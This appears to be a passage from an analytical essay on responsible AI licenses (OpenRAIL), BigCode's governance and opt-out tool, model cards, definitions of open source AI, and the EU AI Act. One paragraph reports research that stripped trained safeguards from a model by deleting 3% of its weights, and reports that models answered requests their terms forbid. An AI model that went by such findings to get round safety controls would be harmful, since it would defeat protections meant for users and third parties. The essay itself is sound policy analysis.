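Both studies compare license labels, so they don't show that 314 developers broke StarCoder's license. An application on GitHub may contain only code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, where the model has its own license. The developer can put that code under the MIT license without relicensing the model, so the rate of actual breaches could be much lower than 35.5%.

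The loss of labels is still a problem for Muñoz Ferrandis's theory, perhaps a bigger one than for the legal theory. Someone who takes an application from GitHub sees an MIT license and may never learn that the model it relies on has use restrictions, so they can't absorb those restrictions as a norm. Copyleft, one of his examples of a license that became a norm, did much better in the 2026 study, with 39.0% of labels surviving from model to application. But it has had decades to become familiar, and some of those developers may have chosen it for their own reasons. From data sets to models, however, 55.8% of machine learning licenses survived and only 0.9% of copyleft ones, so AI developers do seem to pass on the terms of machine learning licenses more readily among themselves.

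### Monitoring, and controls on running models

None of these studies measured whether people obey the restrictions. In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking this "severely lacking." Muñoz Ferrandis didn't contribute to that paper, but three of its four authors had written the 2024 paper with him. McDuff and colleagues explain that a program can scan code to find a RAIL-licensed model but will have difficulty detecting how people use it. They propose public forums for reporting violations, and research on fingerprints for models and watermarks for output. They also expect that some developers will give up on monitoring and try to make their models perform badly at forbidden tasks.

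Muñoz Ferrandis now works on another technical approach through his company, Alinia, which sells controls that apply while a generative AI system is running. Such controls generally check what a user asks or what the model answers, and can block a reply before the user sees it. The pharmacy chain with a BLOOM chatbot could use one to stop the chatbot from giving advice about medicines, even to visitors who had never heard of the license.

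Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without such controls. Henderson and Lemley report in a preprint that researchers have also removed safeguards trained into a model by deleting just 3% of its weights. They add that models readily answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice that their makers' terms forbid.

He had told the panel in 2022 that responsible AI licenses were not a "silver bullet," and his work at Alinia can support licensing as well as benefit from it. The company that sold the pharmacy chain its chatbot has to require the chain to follow the restrictions, which gives the chain a reason to install a filter.

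## Openness, regulation and the other tools of model governance

Muñoz Ferrandis saw licenses as one of several tools for governing a model. *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* places responsible AI licenses alongside model cards, ethical charters and AI regulation. His work from 2022 and 2023 explains how he wanted these tools to fit together, starting from an idea of openness that covers how people build and govern a model as well as who can use it.

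### Opening up the process

BigCode extended BigScience's work on this idea. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) sets out who made the decisions, what resources the project used, and how it treated other people's code and personal data. Muñoz Ferrandis co-wrote the card and belonged to BigCode's core team.

Hugging Face led the project with ServiceNow, a business software company. By May 2023 it had 675 participants, who could join any working group or propose a new one. The groups settled what they could among themselves, and a steering committee led by one person from each company broke ties as a last resort. Applicants generally needed a professional research background, so the project was more open to researchers than to the public. The companies supplied the equivalent of six full-time employees and the computers, including a cluster of 512 processors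 for training StarCoder. Volunteers gave at least as much time, by the project's estimate, but they couldn't have trained the model without the companies.

BigCode also gave programmers outside the project some control over the use of their code. It trained StarCoder on The Stack, 6.4 terabytes of permissively licensed source code from GitHub. In *BigCode*, an August 2023 article for the OECD, Muñoz Ferrandis and Sean Hughes of ServiceNow acknowledge that not all developers want their code used to train models. BigCode therefore built a tool that lets programmers check whether The Stack contains their code and ask for its removal. Anyone can download The Stack after accepting terms that require them to update to the latest version, so that they stop using code BigCode has removed.

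Only 44 people had opted out when BigCode prepared the data for StarCoder. Few programmers may have objected, or few may have known about the opt-out tool. BigCode also held interviews and workshops with 50 people, and nobody it interviewed wanted to opt out. But it found these people through research institutions and events such as the Mozilla Festival, so they were hardly typical of programmers on GitHub. Some who did opt out said BigCode should have asked them first.

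Opting out doesn't always work, either, because other people may have copied the code into their own repositories, and BigCode cannot reliably remove specific information from weights it has already trained. Still, a programmer can opt out without proving a breach or persuading a licensor to act, while someone harassed by a StarCoder user has no comparably simple remedy under the license.

The card also records decisions that outsiders could not learn from a license. BigCode worried that StarCoder might repeat passwords or email addresses from its training data, so it had 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries mark such details in samples of code, then used their work to train a program that finds and masks them. Hughes and colleagues explain how they set the workers' pay and say they rejected most of the labeling services they reviewed because those services gave too little information about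 wages. The account comes from the people who ran the project, but it is specific enough for others to question.

### Charter, model card and license

*Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023), which Muñoz Ferrandis wrote with three colleagues at Hugging Face, is about combining governance documents that serve different purposes. An ethical charter sets out how people ought to use a technology, a license sets out how they shall use it, and technical documentation, such as a model card, sets out how they can use it.

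Members of a project agree on their values in a charter before they build anything. These values guide both the license's terms and what the model card has to report. The model card then informs the license, because a drafter who knows where a model fails can see which uses are likely to cause harm. Regulation can also determine what the card must contain.

BigScience's charter included accessibility as a value, so the license's drafters let people share and reuse BLOOM, and the model card's writers tried to make the card understandable to non-specialists. But the charter also included responsibility, so the drafters added use restrictions. To support reproducibility, the license lets people study and reuse the model, and the card lists the hardware they would need to repeat the training. That information is useful, but a researcher still can't afford the 512 processors listed for StarCoder.

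Each document is meant to make up for a weakness in the others. Pistilli and colleagues accept that charters are often vague and that organizations can pick whichever principles suit them, known as "ethics shopping." A charter is also hard to enforce on its own, so they rely on the license to give it legal force. But they leave enforcement out of their analysis because the law varies so much between countries. Combining the documents therefore doesn't resolve the doubts about whether anyone can enforce the license.

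It also has a timing problem. Pistilli and colleagues want the documents to keep informing one another, so that technical findings can lead a project to reconsider its values. Developers can revise a model card whenever they learn something new, but a license stays with the copies people already have. Suppose a hospital fine-tuned BLOOM, and testing showed that the new version interpreted routine blood tests reliably. The hospital could report this in a new card, but BigScience's medical ban would still apply to the model.

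The BigScience community wrote three consistent documents, but this doesn't show that users behaved better as a result. Pistilli and colleagues call for research on how well the approach works in practice. Its most plausible benefit is that a developer who never opens the license may still read the model card to find out what the model can do.

### The OECD principles

An OECD article from October 2022 took the same approach. It compares the OpenRAIL-M with the OECD AI Principles, an international standard for trustworthy AI. Contractor signed the article as author, but the BigCode Governance Card cites it under Muñoz Ferrandis's name.

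One principle calls for transparency, including making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system. The article matches it with the license's ban on generating content without disclosing that a machine made it. The match is close for BigScience's license but not for OpenRAILs in general, since Stable Diffusion's license left that ban out.

The match with the principle of robustness, security and safety is weaker. Under that principle, developers should ensure traceability, including for decisions made during a system's life. The article cites the pass-down clause, which it says gives the licensor "default decentralized control." But the clause passes on a list of prohibitions, and a company can comply without recording why it changed the model or what data it added. BigCode's later requirement to document modifications comes closer to meeting the principle.

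The article also recommends that governments consider RAILs in their AI strategies and public procurement. McDuff and colleagues reported in 2025 that PEReN, the French government's center of expertise on digital regulation, prefers models that are very open but have a "license which does not allow unethical usage." Muñoz Ferrandis wants almost exactly the same combination.

### Whether an OpenRAIL is open

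Supporters of OpenRAILs accept that these licenses don't meet the Open Source Definition or grant freedom zero. They disagree with critics about whether AI models should have to meet standards written for software to count as open.

At the Open Source Initiative panel, Stefano Maffulli worried that restrictions slow science down. This harm is easy to miss because it affects people who never start a project. A researcher who isn't sure whether a license allows a study may choose another model without telling anyone. Luis Villa, in the article that SonarSource hosts, observes that leaders and funders of open source have often opposed limits on use, whereas AI practitioners are asking for and promoting them. The practitioners know their models better than Maffulli does, but they aren't necessarily better judges of how much a restriction will hinder other researchers.

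The lawyer Kate Downing has made a different objection, that people may close their derivatives of an OpenRAIL model. But the MIT and Apache licenses also allow this, and both count as open source.

Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a European think tank, has argued for rethinking open licensing. BigCode's experience gives his argument some support. Hughes and colleagues note that many programmers chose their licenses before the recent advances in models that write code. Those programmers had agreed to let others reuse their work, but few could have foreseen its use in training such models. A standard based only on the license would miss this problem, which BigCode tried to address with its opt-out.

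The Open Source Initiative wrote a new standard for AI, the Open Source AI Definition of October 2024, but kept its old principle that people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. Developers must provide the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data, though not always the data itself. StarCoder fails this test because of its use restrictions, even though anyone who accepts the terms can download The Stack. Another model could pass while its developer withheld some of the training data. The definition is clear about what users may do, but it is a poor measure of the kind of openness that BigCode practiced.

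The Free Software Foundation, by contrast, has criticized the definition as too lenient. According to *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, the foundation doesn't consider a model free if its training data is nonfree. The post supports this position because collecting and preparing data is often most of the work, and outsiders can't contribute to it if they can't see the data.

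In April 2026 the foundation called RAILs "nonfree and unethical." *RAIL* (wxie, 2026) reproduces the foundation's summary, in which it calls any software license that denies users their freedom nonfree and unethical "by definition." This assumes the point in dispute, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that freedom zero should apply to every AI model.

The longer passages that Slashdot quotes contain a better argument, which is that a restriction also stops people from using a program for the common good. It would stop the hospital researcher who wants to study old test results, for example. The foundation's complaint about unreleased source code and training inputs applies equally to the MIT license, which doesn't require developers to release them either. The foundation prefers strong copyleft and wants organizations that can afford to enforce it to hold the copyrights. But if copyright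 doesn't cover model weights, copyleft on a model would be as hard to enforce through an infringement suit as an OpenRAIL.

Muñoz Ferrandis had given part of his answer three years earlier, when he compared OpenRAILs with the GPL as licenses that express a community's values. The comparison works for the conditions on sharing. But the GPL lets anyone run a program privately for any purpose, a right the free software movement calls freedom zero, whereas an OpenRAIL also restricts people who never share the model.

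His other answer is that openness is one value among several, and BigScience could limit it for the sake of responsibility. This position is coherent and doesn't depend on calling the result open source. The prefix "Open" is more of a problem, because people who know the word from software may assume they can use the model for anything.

### What he expected from the AI Act

When Maffulli raised the danger to science in 2022, Muñoz Ferrandis predicted that the EU's AI Act would give companies a reason to adopt use restrictions. Czechia was then leading the negotiations among member states, and its draft would have extended the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI systems, because customers might put them to high-risk uses. Providers could avoid these rules by ruling out all such uses in their documentation.

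The incentive was real, but BigScience's list would not have been enough to qualify for the exemption. Pistilli and colleagues give critical infrastructure, education and automated hiring as examples of high-risk uses, and the list doesn't rule out any of these fields entirely. The version that member states agreed in December 2022 also denied the exemption to providers who had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. A developer who had chosen an OpenRAIL out of concern about misuse would have found it awkward to claim they had no such reason.

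The final Act, adopted in 2024, has no such exemption for general-purpose models. Whatever uses they forbid, providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 25 still gives providers a much smaller incentive to restrict uses. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to cooperate and supply information, but it doesn't have to hand over the documentation if it had clearly specified that nobody should change the system in this way. A use restriction can do that only if it clearly covers high-risk uses.

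Pistilli and colleagues were more accurate in predicting that the draft's documentation requirements would survive the negotiations largely intact. They thought developers could use model cards to meet these requirements. The final Act keeps technical documentation for high-risk systems and also requires it for general-purpose models. The documentation for general-purpose models must include the license and any acceptable use policy, along with any use restrictions they contain.

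### The open source exemption

The Act exempts providers of some open source models from the first two duties, documenting the model and informing companies that build on it. The license must allow "access, usage, modification, and distribution," and the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, and exempt providers must still meet the duties on copyright and training content.

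The articles of the Act don't settle whether a list of forbidden uses disqualifies a license. The recitals, which courts use to interpret the articles, describe a free and open source license as one that lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute a model. They allow two conditions: users must credit the original provider and keep identical or comparable terms of distribution. A licensor could argue that the pass-down clause is a term of distribution, but the ban on medical advice fits neither condition, because it applies even to someone who runs the model at home and never distributes it. An OpenRAIL therefore probably doesn't qualify as a free and open source license under the recitals' wording.

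The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 leave a licensor room to argue that an OpenRAIL counts as an open-source license. They disqualify licenses that limit a model to research or non-commercial use, or that restrict companies with more than a certain number of users. An OpenRAIL contains no such terms. Its restrictions are also meant to protect other people, while a cap on users mainly protects the licensor's business. This argument is stronger for BigCode's ban on malware than for BigScience's ban on medical advice, which covers a lot of harmless work.

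A developer who wants to be sure of the exemption should therefore choose a license such as Apache 2.0 and put any warnings in the model card, as Microsoft did with separate guidance for its Phi models. A developer who prefers an OpenRAIL should plan for the extra documentation, though a thorough model card of the kind Muñoz Ferrandis recommends would already contain some of it.
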